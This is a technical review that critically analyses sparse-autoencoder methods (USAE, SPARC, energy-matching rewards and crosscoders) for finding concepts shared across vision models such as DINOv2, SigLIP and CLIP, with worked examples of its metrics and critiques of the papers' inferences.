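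One code has to describe the same patch in all three models, so the patches must line up. SigLIP has no class token, so the researchers dropped the class token from the other two models. They also interpolated DINOv2's grid of patches to match the 16-by-16-pixel patches of SigLIP and ViT. They standardised each model's activations, using the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 random samples, so that the model with the largest activations would not dominate the loss.

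The paper's appendix also describes two changes to the basic recipe. The encoder includes a ReLU and batch normalisation, which rescales each latent using its values across a batch. The loss adds up the absolute errors instead of using the Frobenius norm. The researchers found that this made training easier and gave more interpretable concepts. Adding more models made the results more sensitive to such settings, and they had to search for a combination that worked.

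### Predicting one model from another's code

If the code captures shared concepts, DINOv2's code for a patch should help predict SigLIP's activation for the same patch. Thasarathan and colleagues measured this prediction, called cross-reconstruction, with $R^2$ for every pair of models.

| Model that supplies the code | $R^2$ for SigLIP | $R^2$ for DINOv2 | $R^2$ for ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
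| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

All the scores are well above 0, so every model's code contains some information about the other two. SigLIP's code explains 36% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, a little under half of the 77% that DINOv2's own code explains. For the other pairs, one model's code explains 42% to 58% as much of the variance in the second model's activations as the second model's own code does.

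SAEs trained on one model at a time reached an average $R^2$ of about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for each of the others. Sharing the code lowered this by about 0.03 for DINOv2 and 0.1 for SigLIP and ViT.

It is hard to tell from the cross-reconstruction scores how much the models share. As with linear maps, a few high-variance directions can account for most of an $R^2$. A low score could also come from the code, which keeps only $K$ numbers per patch. A least-squares map between the same patch activations, without the sparse code, would show how much the code lowers the scores. Moayeri and colleagues got scores above 0.6 for many pairs of models with such maps, but they used one vector per image, which may be easier to predict than single patches.

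The dictionary also works on images unlike its training data. When it reconstructed each model's activations from that model alone, $R^2$ on a collection of textures was 0.69 for DINOv2, 0.54 for SigLIP and 0.46 for ViT. On photographs of celebrities it was 0.75, 0.52 and 0.45. Some latents kept a recognisable meaning across collections. One that responded to checkerboard tiles in the textures also responded to sudoku and crossword grids in ImageNet, and a latent for animals' lower jaws also responded to human jaws.

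### Do the models use a latent equally often?

Cross-reconstruction describes the whole code at once. To examine single latents, Thasarathan and colleagues run each model's own encoder on the ImageNet validation images and record where each latent fires, meaning that its value exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Let $F_k^{(i)}$ be the set of patches on which latent $k$ fires for model $i$. The model's share of all the latent's firings is

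$$p_k^{(i)}=\frac{|F_k^{(i)}|}{\sum_{j}|F_k^{(j)}|},$$

and the firing entropy of the latent is

$$\text{FE}_k=\frac{\sum_{i} p_k^{(i)}\,\log\big(1/p_k^{(i)}\big)}{\log M} .$$

Dividing by $\log M$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. With three models, typical cases are:

| How the firings divide among the three models | Firing entropy |
|---|---|
| Equally among all three | $\log 3/\log 3=1$ |
| Equally between two, none in the third | $\log 2/\log 3=0.63$ |
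| All in one model | $0$ |
| 77% in one, 11.5% in each of the others | $0.64$ |

More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents had the maximum entropy, and very few had an entropy below 0.2. A second group had values around 0.6. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret these as latents that two models share equally, which should have about that value. The last row of the table shows another way to get such a value, so some of these latents may belong mainly to one model. Listing the three shares for each latent would show which ones do.

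A high entropy also doesn't show that a latent detects the same thing in each model. A latent that fires on 500 patches of grass in DINOv2, 500 of sky in SigLIP and 500 of brick in ViT has an entropy of 1.

### Do they use it on the same patches?

The second measure deals with this problem. A co-fire is a patch on which a latent fires in all the models. If $C_k$ is the set of co-fires for latent $k$, the co-fire proportion for model $i$ is

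$$\text{CFP}_k^{(i)}=\frac{|C_k|}{|F_k^{(i)}|}.$$

This measure is the share of the latent's firings in one model that also occur in the other models. It is 0 for the latent that fires on grass, sky and brick.

Thasarathan and colleagues computed the proportion for the 1,000 latents with the most influence on each model's reconstruction. The average was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.34 for SigLIP and 0.33 for ViT. For the 100 or so latents with the highest proportions, it was between 0.5 and 0.8.

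These values are probably far above chance for most latents. If a latent fired independently on 1% of the patches in each model, only 0.01% of its firings in one model would coincide with firings in both of the others. But the chance level rises quickly with frequency, reaching 25% for a latent that fires on half of all patches. The paper doesn't report a chance level for each latent or the value of $\tau$, which affects every count.

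An average of 0.27 is fairly low for someone who wants to reuse a latent's meaning across models. When one of these latents fires in DINOv2, it fails to fire in at least one of the other two models about three times out of four. Names therefore transfer well only for the most consistent latents. Two models may agree more often, since a co-fire requires the latent to fire in all three.

DINOv2's lower average doesn't support Thasarathan and colleagues' inference that SigLIP and ViT share more concepts with each other. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 patches in DINOv2, 500 in SigLIP and 400 in ViT, and fires in all three models on 200 of the same patches. The proportions are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and DINOv2's is lowest only because the latent fires most often there. The averages may also differ because each model has its own list of 1,000 latents. Testing the claim would require counting the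 patches on which a latent fires in both SigLIP and ViT, whether or not it fires in DINOv2.

The cross-reconstruction scores even give slight evidence for the opposite. DINOv2's code predicts ViT's activations better than SigLIP's code does (0.31 against 0.25), and it predicts SigLIP's about as well as ViT's code does (0.31 against 0.30).

### Are universal concepts the important ones?

Thasarathan and colleagues measure the importance of a latent by its energy, the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction:

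$$\text{Energy}(k)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[z_k]\,d_k\,\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[z_k]$ is the latent's average value over all patches and $d_k$ is its dictionary vector. Energy and the number of co-fires had a correlation of 0.63 over all latents, and of 0.89 over those with more than 1,000 co-fires. The researchers conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

However, both measures increase with how often a latent fires. Suppose two latents differ only in how often they fire. Each has a dictionary vector of length 1 and a value of 2 whenever it fires, and 30% of its firings are co-fires.

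| | Fires on 10% of patches | Fires on 1% of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Co-fires in 100,000 patches | 3,000 | 300 |
| Average value | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Co-fire proportion | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first latent has ten times as many co-fires as the second and a hundred times the energy, but agreement between the models is the same for both. In a set of latents like these, co-fires would correlate strongly with energy even though importance and agreement were unrelated.

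The conclusion may still be right. Common patterns such as colours and edges help reconstruct many images, and it would be surprising if only one model had learned them. A better test would use the co-fire proportion, corrected for chance, and compare only latents that fire about equally often.

The paper's examples suggest that the shared latents have clear meanings. Among the 100 with the highest energy, the researchers found latents for yellow, blue, the background behind a bird, and thin, wiry objects. Others responded to bolts, dogs' faces except for the eyes, animals' open jaws, and the faces of animals in a group. The researchers selected these eight examples, so they can't establish how many of the 100 are equally clear. They also report that they could not identify a meaning for a small percentage of the latents.

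### Does joint training find new concepts?

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and compared its dictionary with the USAE's dictionary for the same model. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so their vectors can be compared directly. They paired the vectors with the Hungarian algorithm and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors that had the dictionary's mean and variance.

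| | Area under the curve | Pairs with a cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.30 | 23% |
| DINOv2 | 0.36 | 26% |
| ViT | 0.41 | 38% |
| Random vectors | 0.13 | 0% |

The curve in the first column plots the fraction of pairs whose cosine is above a threshold, as the threshold rises from 0 to 1. If no cosine is negative, the area under the curve is the average cosine. For example, if two pairs have cosines of 0.2 and 0.6, the fraction is 1 up to a threshold of 0.2 and 0.5 from there to 0.6, so the area is $0.2+0.5\times0.4=0.4$, which is also the average of the two cosines.

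The overlap is clearly greater than for random vectors, so the USAE recovers some of the concepts that the separate SAEs find. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the unmatched concepts as a sign that universal training discovers concepts that separate training may miss. But random vectors are the wrong baseline for that claim, because two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also differ.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide a more suitable baseline in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with different random seeds, paired the vectors in the same way, and got an average cosine of about 0.5. The USAE's 0.36 for DINOv2 is much closer to this than to a perfect score of 1. The two experiments used different training settings, so the remaining gap of 0.14 isn't a precise estimate of what joint training changes. Still, most of the mismatch could occur without joint training.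 *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the remedy that Fel and colleagues proposed, but not this baseline, on the grounds that their archetypal SAEs all started from the same dictionary.

The threshold of 0.5 is also generous. Fel and colleagues describe one concept, for rabbits, as having no counterpart in a second training run, although its highest cosine there was 0.58. Even when two dictionary vectors have a high cosine, their latents may affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore checks matched DINOv2 latents separately for their effect on the output, and finds that more pairs pass this check in layer 11 than in layer 6.

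When Thasarathan and colleagues compared only the 1,000 latents with the most co-fires, the average cosine rose to 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. They conclude that universal concepts are more likely to appear in separate SAEs. Frequency could again explain part of the rise, since latents with many co-fires must fire often. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that high-energy latents recur across seeds much more reliably than rare ones.

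Showing that a USAE finds new concepts would require training several separate SAEs with the same settings but different seeds, then looking for USAE latents that none of them contains. More consistent dictionaries would make this easier. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) replaces the SAE's encoder with an optimisation that finds the best sparse code for each input. This improved the agreement between dictionaries from different seeds by 17.6% over the average of six kinds of SAE.

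### Concepts that only one model uses

Latents with low firing entropy fire almost entirely in one model. Thasarathan and colleagues found that the themes of these latents differed between DINOv2 and SigLIP.

| Latents that fire for DINOv2 | Latents that fire for SigLIP |
|---|---|
| Lines that converge towards a vanishing point | Star shapes, and the word "star" or some of its letters |
| Scenes tilted or viewed at an angle, with separate latents for left and right | Musical instruments and printed music notes |
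| Groups of objects at different depths, and surfaces that slope uphill | The letter C |
| Corners and top faces of boxes, and the brims of domes | |

The SigLIP latents fit the argument that captions encourage a model to represent printed words. The star latent also connects the printed word "star" with the shape. Matching images to captions encourages this connection, since a caption containing "star" may belong to a picture of either the word or the shape. The USAE used no activations from SigLIP's text encoder, so the connection must already exist in the image encoder.

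The researchers attribute DINOv2's geometric latents to its two training objectives, matching crops and predicting hidden patches. *Into the Rabbit Hull* also found concepts for perspective lines in DINOv2, which makes it more likely that the model really represents them.

It is less certain that SigLIP lacks them. A latent can be silent in SigLIP for several other reasons:

- SigLIP may represent converging lines too weakly for the latent to be among the $K$ largest. If $K$ were 32 and the latent ranked 33rd on every patch, it would never fire, although a linear classifier might easily detect the lines.
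- SigLIP's encoder may use a different latent for the same pattern. The loss discourages this, but doesn't prevent it.
- SigLIP may represent the lines only in an earlier layer, and the USAE covers only the last one.

A linear probe for converging lines, trained on SigLIP's activations, would test the first two possibilities. If the probe failed, that would be much better evidence that the concept is missing. The paper shows examples but does not count how many of DINOv2's latents concern geometry or how many of SigLIP's concern text. The two models also differ in their training images, so captions may not explain every difference.

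Because training favored shared concepts, the low-entropy latents that still appeared are more credible as real differences between the models. But other concepts that only DINOv2 represents may never have got a latent, so the small number of low-entropy latents doesn't show that such concepts are rare.

### Drawing one concept for each model

Even when a latent fires in all the models, each may respond to a slightly different pattern. Activation maximisation is a way to see which pattern a model responds to most. It starts from an image and repeatedly adjusts it to make a chosen unit or latent more active. With a USAE, researchers can do this for the same latent in several models, which Thasarathan and colleagues call coordinated activation maximisation. For latent $k$ and model $i$, they look for the image

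$$x_\star^{(i)}=\arg\max_{x}\;z_k^{(i)}(x)-\lambda R(x),$$

where $z_k^{(i)}(x)$ is the latent's value when model $i$ processes the image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images. The optimisation runs separately for each model, so only the number of the latent connects the resulting pictures.

Without some restriction, the result usually looks like noise, so the group used MACO, a method that treats an image as a sum of waves. MACO keeps each wave's strength fixed and changes only its position, known as its phase.

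For latents such as curves, crosses, round objects and keypads, this produced recognisable pictures in all three models. Simple patterns were larger in DINOv2's pictures, and DINOv2 also responded more strongly than the other models to large curves in photographs. A latent that was active on brown grass in photographs produced pictures of birds as well as grass in some of the models. The pictures for SigLIP's own latents combined objects with printed text.

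The photographs alone would suggest that the latent means brown grass, but the birds in the generated pictures suggest that, for some models, it also responds to animals that tend to appear there. However, a generated picture shows what drives a latent to an extreme value, which may be unlike anything that activates it in ordinary photographs. DINOv2's larger patterns might also come from interpolating its patch grid, which blends neighbouring patches. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the pictures by eye. They could test the difference in scale by showing all three models the same curves at several sizes and measuring how the latent's value changes in each.

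## What happens when all models must use the same features for the same image?

A universal sparse autoencoder gives each latent the same index in every model, but each model's encoder still activates its own $K$ latents for a patch. Thasarathan and colleagues found that a latent that fires in one model therefore often stays silent in another. SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, requires all the models to use the same set of latents for each image, although the models can activate them at different strengths.

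The main experiment joins three streams: DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder, and CLIP's text encoder, which receives a caption of the same image. The training data is Open Images, 1.7 million photographs with captions and labels. Each stream gives one vector for the whole image or caption, so a latent shows that a pattern is present but not where it is. SPARC has 8,192 latents and $K=64$.

### One set of latents for every stream

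Each stream $s$ has its own linear encoder, which turns an activation into a score $h^s_k$ for every latent $k$. An ordinary TopK rule would keep the $K$ highest scores in each stream. SPARC's rule, Global TopK, first adds up the streams' scores and then makes one choice for all of them:

$$I=\text{TopK}\Big(\sum_s h^s\Big),\qquad z^s_k=\begin{cases}\max(h^s_k,\,0)&\text{if }k\in I,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

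Suppose there are two streams, four latents and $K=2$, and the image shows a dog on grass beside a printed sign.

| | Dog | Grass | Fence | Printed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO's scores | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| CLIP's scores | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| DINO's code | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP's code | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With separate TopK rules, DINO would keep the latents for dog and grass, and CLIP would keep those for dog and printed text. Global TopK selects dog and printed text for both. DINO then loses its grass latent, and only its dog latent stays active, because its score for printed text is negative and becomes zero. So the streams share a list of latents that may be active, but a latent on that list can still be zero in one of them.

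### Reconstructing each stream from the others' codes

Choosing the same latents doesn't ensure that they mean the same thing in each stream. SPARC therefore also trains every stream's code to reconstruct the other streams' activations. If $D_t$ is the decoder of stream $t$, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{s}E\big(x^s,D_s(z^s)\big)+\lambda\sum_{s\neq t}E\big(x^t,D_t(z^s)\big),\qquad E(x,\hat x)=\frac{\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

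The first sum covers each stream's reconstruction from its own code, and the second covers every reconstruction from another stream's code. Dividing by $\|x\|^2$ stops streams with large activations from dominating the loss. Unlike a USAE, SPARC encodes all the streams at every step, so ten streams need 100 reconstructions. Training is still fast because the encoders' activations are computed only once. On one graphics card, it took under 25 minutes for three streams and about two hours for ten.

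To continue the example, let DINO's activation be $(4,3,0)$, with dictionary vectors along the first axis for dog, the second for grass and the third for printed text. Let CLIP's activation be $(5,3)$, with printed text along the first axis and dog along the second. With all offsets set to zero, the errors are:

| | From DINO's code | From CLIP's code |
|---|---|---|
| DINO's activation | $9/25=0.36$ | $35/25=1.40$ |
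| CLIP's activation | $26/34=0.76$ | $0$ |

With $\lambda=1$, the loss is 2.52. The largest error comes from CLIP's strength of 5 for printed text, which adds $(0,0,5)$ to the predicted DINO activation, although the actual activation is zero along that axis. Training can reduce this error by lowering the strength. But once the strength falls below 4, the sum for printed text falls below 3, and Global TopK selects grass instead. CLIP then loses a concept needed to represent this image because that concept doesn't help predict DINO's activation.

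SPARC thus favours shared concepts even more strongly than a USAE does. A concept that only one model represents is less likely to be selected than one that several models score highly, and using it raises the errors for the other models.

### Do the streams agree on what a latent detects?

To test whether a latent has the same meaning in two streams, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues find the 50 test images that activate it most in each stream and count the labels of those images. If $u_c$ and $v_c$ are the two streams' counts for label $c$, their generalised Jaccard similarity is

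$$J=\frac{\sum_{c}\min(u_c,v_c)}{\sum_{c}\max(u_c,v_c)} .$$

$J$ is 1 if the counts are identical and 0 if the streams have no label in common. For example, suppose each image has one label, and the top images are 40 tigers and 10 leopards in DINO but 30 tigers and 20 leopards in CLIP. Then $J=(30+10)/(40+20)=0.67$. Open Images arranges its labels in a tree, and replacing both labels with their common ancestor "carnivore" would raise the score to 1.

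The published score is the average over latents and pairs of streams. With the original labels, the four versions of the method scored:

| | Global TopK | Separate TopK |
|---|---|---|
| With cross-reconstruction | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Without cross-reconstruction | 0.73 | 0.17 |

A USAE that the group trained on the same three streams scored 0.22.

The version with neither feature provides a chance level. Nothing in its training connects the streams, so latent 500 in DINO has no particular relation to latent 500 in CLIP. It still scores 0.17, presumably because labels such as "person" are common in the collection. The USAE and separate TopK with cross-reconstruction are therefore only slightly better than chance here.

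Confusion between similar categories explains little of the gap between SPARC's score of 0.80 and 1, since merging all the labels into one raises the score only to 0.81. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in the counts, which can occur even when two streams respond to the same category.

Dead latents, which never fire, could also lower the score. They make up 15.6% of SPARC's latents with cross-reconstruction but less than 2% without it. If each counts as 0 in the average, the live latents score about 0.95 with cross-reconstruction and 0.75 without it. Cross-reconstruction would then raise the score by about 0.20 among live latents, compared with 0.07 among all latents (from 0.73 to 0.80).

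### Predicting DINO from CLIP's code

The second kind of evidence is cross-reconstruction $R^2$. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on several combinations of ten encoders. One combination had five image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP 2, and the classifiers ViT and Swin. Another added five text encoders, including those of CLIP and SigLIP 2.

| | DINO from its own code | DINO from CLIP's code | CLIP from its own code | CLIP from DINO's code |
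|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image encoders, Global TopK | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Five image encoders, separate TopK | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| All ten encoders, Global TopK | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| All ten encoders, separate TopK | −0.41 | −2.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

With five image encoders, Global TopK nearly doubles the score for predicting DINO from CLIP's image encoder. Its advantage is smaller when predicting CLIP from DINO.

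As expected from the loss of the grass latent, sharing the latents usually makes a stream's own reconstruction worse. In tests with different numbers of latents and values of $K$, Global TopK raised the average error $E$ of these reconstructions by 0.03 to 0.06, but lowered the error of reconstructions from other streams' codes by 0.04 to 0.16. Increasing $\lambda$ beyond 1 made the streams' own reconstructions worse without improving cross-reconstruction much.

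The loss is larger for some pairs. When SPARC joined only the image and text encoders of SigLIP 2, the image encoder's $R^2$ from its own code was 0.49, compared with 0.70 for separate TopK, a loss of almost a third of the explained variance.

The comparison with USAE is less reliable. In a run with DINOv2, ViT and Swin, the group's USAE reconstructed DINOv2's activations from DINOv2's own code with an $R^2$ of only 0.18, whereas Thasarathan and colleagues had reported 0.77. The two experiments used different activations, but such a large gap suggests that the rerun's settings didn't suit USAE. For instance, Thasarathan and colleagues standardised the activations, but the group doesn't mention doing so. SPARC wasn't reliable with these three models either, with an $R^2$ of −1.57 for Swin from Swin's own code.

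Some of the rerun's other scores cast doubt on the $R^2$ values for text. With all ten encoders, the USAE predicted the activations of the text encoder E5 almost as well from DINO's code (0.790) as from E5's own (0.794). An image code is very unlikely to contain that much about the wording of a caption. More likely, the USAE predicted nearly the same vector for every caption, and this way of computing $R^2$ scores such predictions highly. The USAE scored about 0 when predicting DINO's activations from every code, so the problem probably affects DINO's scores much less.

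### How much of the agreement is built in?

Global TopK would produce some agreement even if the streams had little in common, because it chooses one set of latents per image for all streams, and a latent can be active on an image only if it is in that set. This is an inference from the method, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues don't test it directly.

SPARC selects only 64 of 8,192 latents for each image, so an average latent is available for about 880 of the roughly 113,000 test images. Every stream's top 50 must come from those same 880 images. Suppose 80% of them show dogs and the rest all have different labels. If two streams' top 50s were chosen at random, they would share about 40 dog labels and each have about 10 other labels that don't match, which gives $J=40/60=0.67$ even though the streams' strengths are meaningless. For a latent that is available for fewer than 50 images, the lists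 are nearly identical by construction.

The joint choice can even make a stream appear to have information it lacks. Suppose $K=1$ and CLIP doesn't encode whether a mug's handle is on the left or right.

| | DINO's scores (left, right) | CLIP's scores (left, right) | Sum | CLIP's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle on the left | $(3,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(4,1)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Handle on the right | $(0,3)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,4)$ | $(0,1)$ |

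CLIP's scores are the same for both mugs, but its codes differ because DINO's scores determined which latent to keep. Anyone inspecting the codes would conclude that CLIP has separate latents for left and right handles. DINO's decoder could also reconstruct the handle's position from CLIP's code, which would make the cross-reconstruction score too high. A choice of 64 latents out of 8,192 can carry more than 500 bits, so CLIP's codes could contain a lot of information that came only from DINO.

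The ablations support this concern. Without cross-reconstruction, training doesn't directly push a latent to mean the same thing in each stream, yet Global TopK still scores 0.73. This may partly reflect real agreement, since streams whose scores reinforce each other have more influence on the choice of latents. But the four versions rank very differently on a retrieval test. For each image, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took CLIP's code and checked whether the most similar DINO code belonged to the same image. They ran the test on Open Images and, with separately trained versions, on COCO, a smaller collection of everyday scenes.

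| | Jaccard, Open Images | Retrieval, Open Images (%) | Retrieval, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK, with cross-reconstruction | 0.80 | 35.2 | 76.2 |
| Separate TopK, with cross-reconstruction | 0.26 | 36.6 | 69.4 |
| Global TopK, without cross-reconstruction | 0.73 | 7.8 | 25.9 |
| Separate TopK, without cross-reconstruction | 0.17 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Sharing the latents matters most for the Jaccard score, while cross-reconstruction matters most for retrieval. On Open Images, adding Global TopK to cross-reconstruction doesn't improve retrieval. Retrieval requires identifying one particular image, whereas the Jaccard score only requires the right labels. Even so, if a Jaccard score of 0.73 meant that CLIP's and DINO's codes were nearly interchangeable, retrieval should score much higher than 7.8%.

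A direct test would be to keep the trained SPARC, choose each stream's 64 latents from its own scores alone, and recompute the Jaccard score and $R^2$. In the mug example, CLIP's code would then be the same for both mugs. The appendices don't include this test. They show searches with outside photographs and captions, for which the other streams are missing, but only as examples, and they don't explain how SPARC chooses the latents in that case.

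### Can one stream make the choice for all?

A plain sum gives more influence to streams with larger scores. If all of DINO's scores in the dog example were ten times larger, the sums would be 43, 30, 11 and −5, and Global TopK would select dog and grass, the same two that DINO's scores alone would select. The cross-reconstruction loss discourages large differences in score size between streams, because each stream's code must also work with the other streams' dictionaries. But it doesn't rule them out, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues didn't measure each stream's influence. They could do so by counting how many of the 64 shared latents are also in each stream's own top 64.

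The ten-encoder run gives some indirect evidence. DINO's $R^2$ from its own code fell from 0.68 with the five image encoders to 0.38 with all ten. On average, $R^2$ fell by 0.17 for the image encoders but only 0.05 for the text encoders, relative to runs with only image or only text encoders. One explanation is that the text encoders largely determine which latents are used. All five receive the same caption, so they may give high scores to the same latents, while the image encoders' scores may agree less. However, the text encoders' $R^2$ values may be inflated, which could also explain their smaller drop.

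Separate TopK did far worse on some streams in this run. Its $R^2$ for reconstructing Swin was −9 from Swin's own code and −222 from the code of SigLIP 2's text encoder. With Global TopK, every score was positive. Global TopK therefore makes training on many streams more stable, but it describes each image encoder less completely.

### Dead latents and labels

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues describe dead latents as a major problem for joint dictionaries, because a latent that is dead in one stream can't be compared across all three. With separate TopK and cross-reconstruction, 45% of the latents were dead in CLIP's text stream, and only 44% were alive in all three streams. With SPARC, 84.4% were alive in all three, and the other 15.6% (about 1,280) were dead in all three.

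The paper's conclusion that SPARC eliminates dead latents is therefore wrong. SPARC eliminates only the latents that are dead in some streams but alive in others. A latent being alive in all three streams is also little evidence that it represents the same concept in each. With separate TopK and no cross-reconstruction, 85.7% of latents were alive in all three streams, slightly more than with SPARC, but their Jaccard score was at chance.

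A latent can also agree across streams without having a clear meaning. If its top images are the same mix of cars, cakes and dogs in DINO and CLIP, its Jaccard score is 1. Label purity addresses this by measuring the share of a latent's 50 top images that have its most common label. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues name a latent after that label if its purity exceeds 0.3, which requires only 16 of the 50 images. More than 500 latents are named "person" and nearly 300 are named "car". Some of them are active on images that contain neither, so the names are often too broad or wrong.

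Another test measured how well the best single latent predicts whether an image has a given label. It used 432 labels, with equal numbers of images with and without the label, and measured cross-entropy loss, for which guessing gives 0.693. SPARC had the highest loss of the four versions in every stream. For DINO, its loss was 0.541 (equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 58%), while the others ranged from 0.517 (about 60%) to 0.527. The difference is small, but it suggests that making latents agree across models doesn't make them better detectors of ordinary categories.

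### Finding objects in DINO with words

Shared latents make it possible to compare a caption with an image in DINO, even though DINO has no text encoder. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues take the dot product of CLIP's code for a category name and DINO's code for an image. An existing attribution method then uses gradients to produce a heatmap of the parts of the image that contributed to this number. A second version replaces the dot product with the summed strengths of latents that are often active for the category.

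They tested the heatmaps on COCO, using SPARC models trained on Open Images. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Separate TopK | Global TopK |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, similarity to the category name | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| CLIP, similarity to the category name | 0.102 | 0.138 |
| DINO, summed latents | 0.136 | 0.137 |
| CLIP, summed latents | 0.123 | 0.131 |

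The same attribution method scored 0.157 when applied to CLIP's ordinary image-text similarity, without SPARC, and 0.305 when applied to DETR, a network trained to detect objects. So a text search through DINO scores close to CLIP's own result, but both are poor, and sharing the latents raises DINO's score by only 0.014.

It is also unclear how much the heatmaps depend on the query words. In a photograph of a bedroom, the queries "wall", "lamps" and "pillows" produced almost the same map, centred on the bed. A search for "grass" highlighted a dog. CLIP's ordinary similarity highlighted the right region for each query in these examples. Many COCO photographs have one prominent object, so a heatmap that always marked it might score fairly well. Scoring each heatmap against the outline of a different category in the same image would show whether the words matter.

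SPARC works with one vector per image, which may explain some of these failures. A latent for "bedroom" can help match images with captions even if it doesn't distinguish the lamp from the bed. Talk2DINO, which matches text to DINOv2's patches directly, is better suited to this task, although its scores come from a different test.

### Encouraging equal energy instead

A softer approach rewards agreement without fixing which latents are active. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, do this for images and captions within one CLIP-type model. They assume that a concept shared by images and captions has the same energy in both, where energy is the average squared strength $\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]$.

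Their training adds a small reward for similar codes to the usual loss of a sparse autoencoder:

$$L=L_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(z_i^{\text{image}},z_i^{\text{text}}\big),$$

where $b$ is the number of image-caption pairs in a batch and $\beta$ is about 0.0001. Each input still gets its own choice of latents. In the example of the dog beside a sign, DINO could keep grass and CLIP could keep printed text, and the loss would rise only slightly.

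The reward lowered $R^2$ by at most 0.022 on six models, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Dhimoïla and colleagues also used artificial data to check whether the reward creates shared concepts that aren't there. When the true shared concepts had identical directions in both kinds of data, the reward raised the accuracy of matching latents to true concepts from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the reward. The SPARC experiments lack this kind of control, although this test covers only data built to fit the group's assumptions.

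Equal energy is limited evidence of a shared meaning. A latent with strength 2 on a quarter of the images and strength 1 on every caption has an energy of 1 in both, despite following different patterns. The assumption of equal energy can also fail for concepts that are shared. Grass appears in many photographs whose captions don't mention it, so a grass latent should have more energy for images than for captions. This second problem would be smaller between DINO and CLIP's image encoder, since both receive the photograph, but the method would need a separate encoder and dictionary for each model.

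Because the reward is weak, latents that respond only to images or only to captions can remain after training. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that these latents account for the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP-type models to place images and captions in separate regions of their shared space. Removing them closed the gap without harming the models' performance, which suggests that the latents active for both images and captions carry the information needed to match the two.

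## How can shared concepts be separated from those of one model?

USAE and SPARC push models towards common latents, so they are poorly suited to finding concepts that only CLIP or only DINO represents. Other methods try to separate shared concepts from those specific to one model. Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from studying language models with a joint dictionary called a crosscoder.

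### One code for two models

A crosscoder takes the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of two models on the same input and computes a single code for both:

$$f=\text{BatchTopK}\Big(\tfrac12\big(W^Ax^A+W^Bx^B\big)\Big),\qquad \hat x^A=\sum_k f_k\,d^A_k,\qquad \hat x^B=\sum_k f_k\,d^B_k .$$

In a USAE or SPARC, each model has its own strength for a latent. In a crosscoder, the strength $f_k$ is the same for both models, so a latent can't fire in one and stay silent in the other. Any difference between the models has to appear in the dictionary vectors. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm,

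$$R_k=\frac{\|d^A_k\|}{\|d^A_k\|+\|d^B_k\|} .$$

It is 1 if the latent affects only model A's reconstruction, 0 if it affects only model B's, and 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long.

The crosscoder's loss adds up both models' errors, so, like the USAE's loss, it favours concepts that reduce both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tested this on artificial activations built from known concepts. Every version of the crosscoder trained in the paper learned the shared concepts before those of a single model.

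They also compared two real language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Even the latents most biased towards one model were still connected to the other. The 500 most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, meaning the Llama vector was about eight times as long as the Qwen vector. For the 500 most biased towards Qwen, the Qwen vector was about five times as long. Calling such latents exclusive to one model therefore requires a somewhat arbitrary cut-off.

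### When the lengths mislead

Early crosscoders kept their codes sparse with a penalty on each latent's strength multiplied by the lengths of its vectors. This penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length 5 to model A's activation and one of length 1 to model B's whenever it is present. If the crosscoder reconstructs these with lengths $a$ and $b$, the loss from this concept is

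$$(5-a)^2+(1-b)^2+\lambda(a+b) .$$

The minimum is at $a=5-\lambda/2$ and $b=1-\lambda/2$, with any negative value replaced by zero. When $\lambda=2$, the lengths are 4 and 0, so the relative norm is 1. Model B represents the concept, but the crosscoder has dropped it from B's dictionary because this lowers the penalty. BatchTopK avoids this problem by limiting the number of active latents instead of penalizing length.

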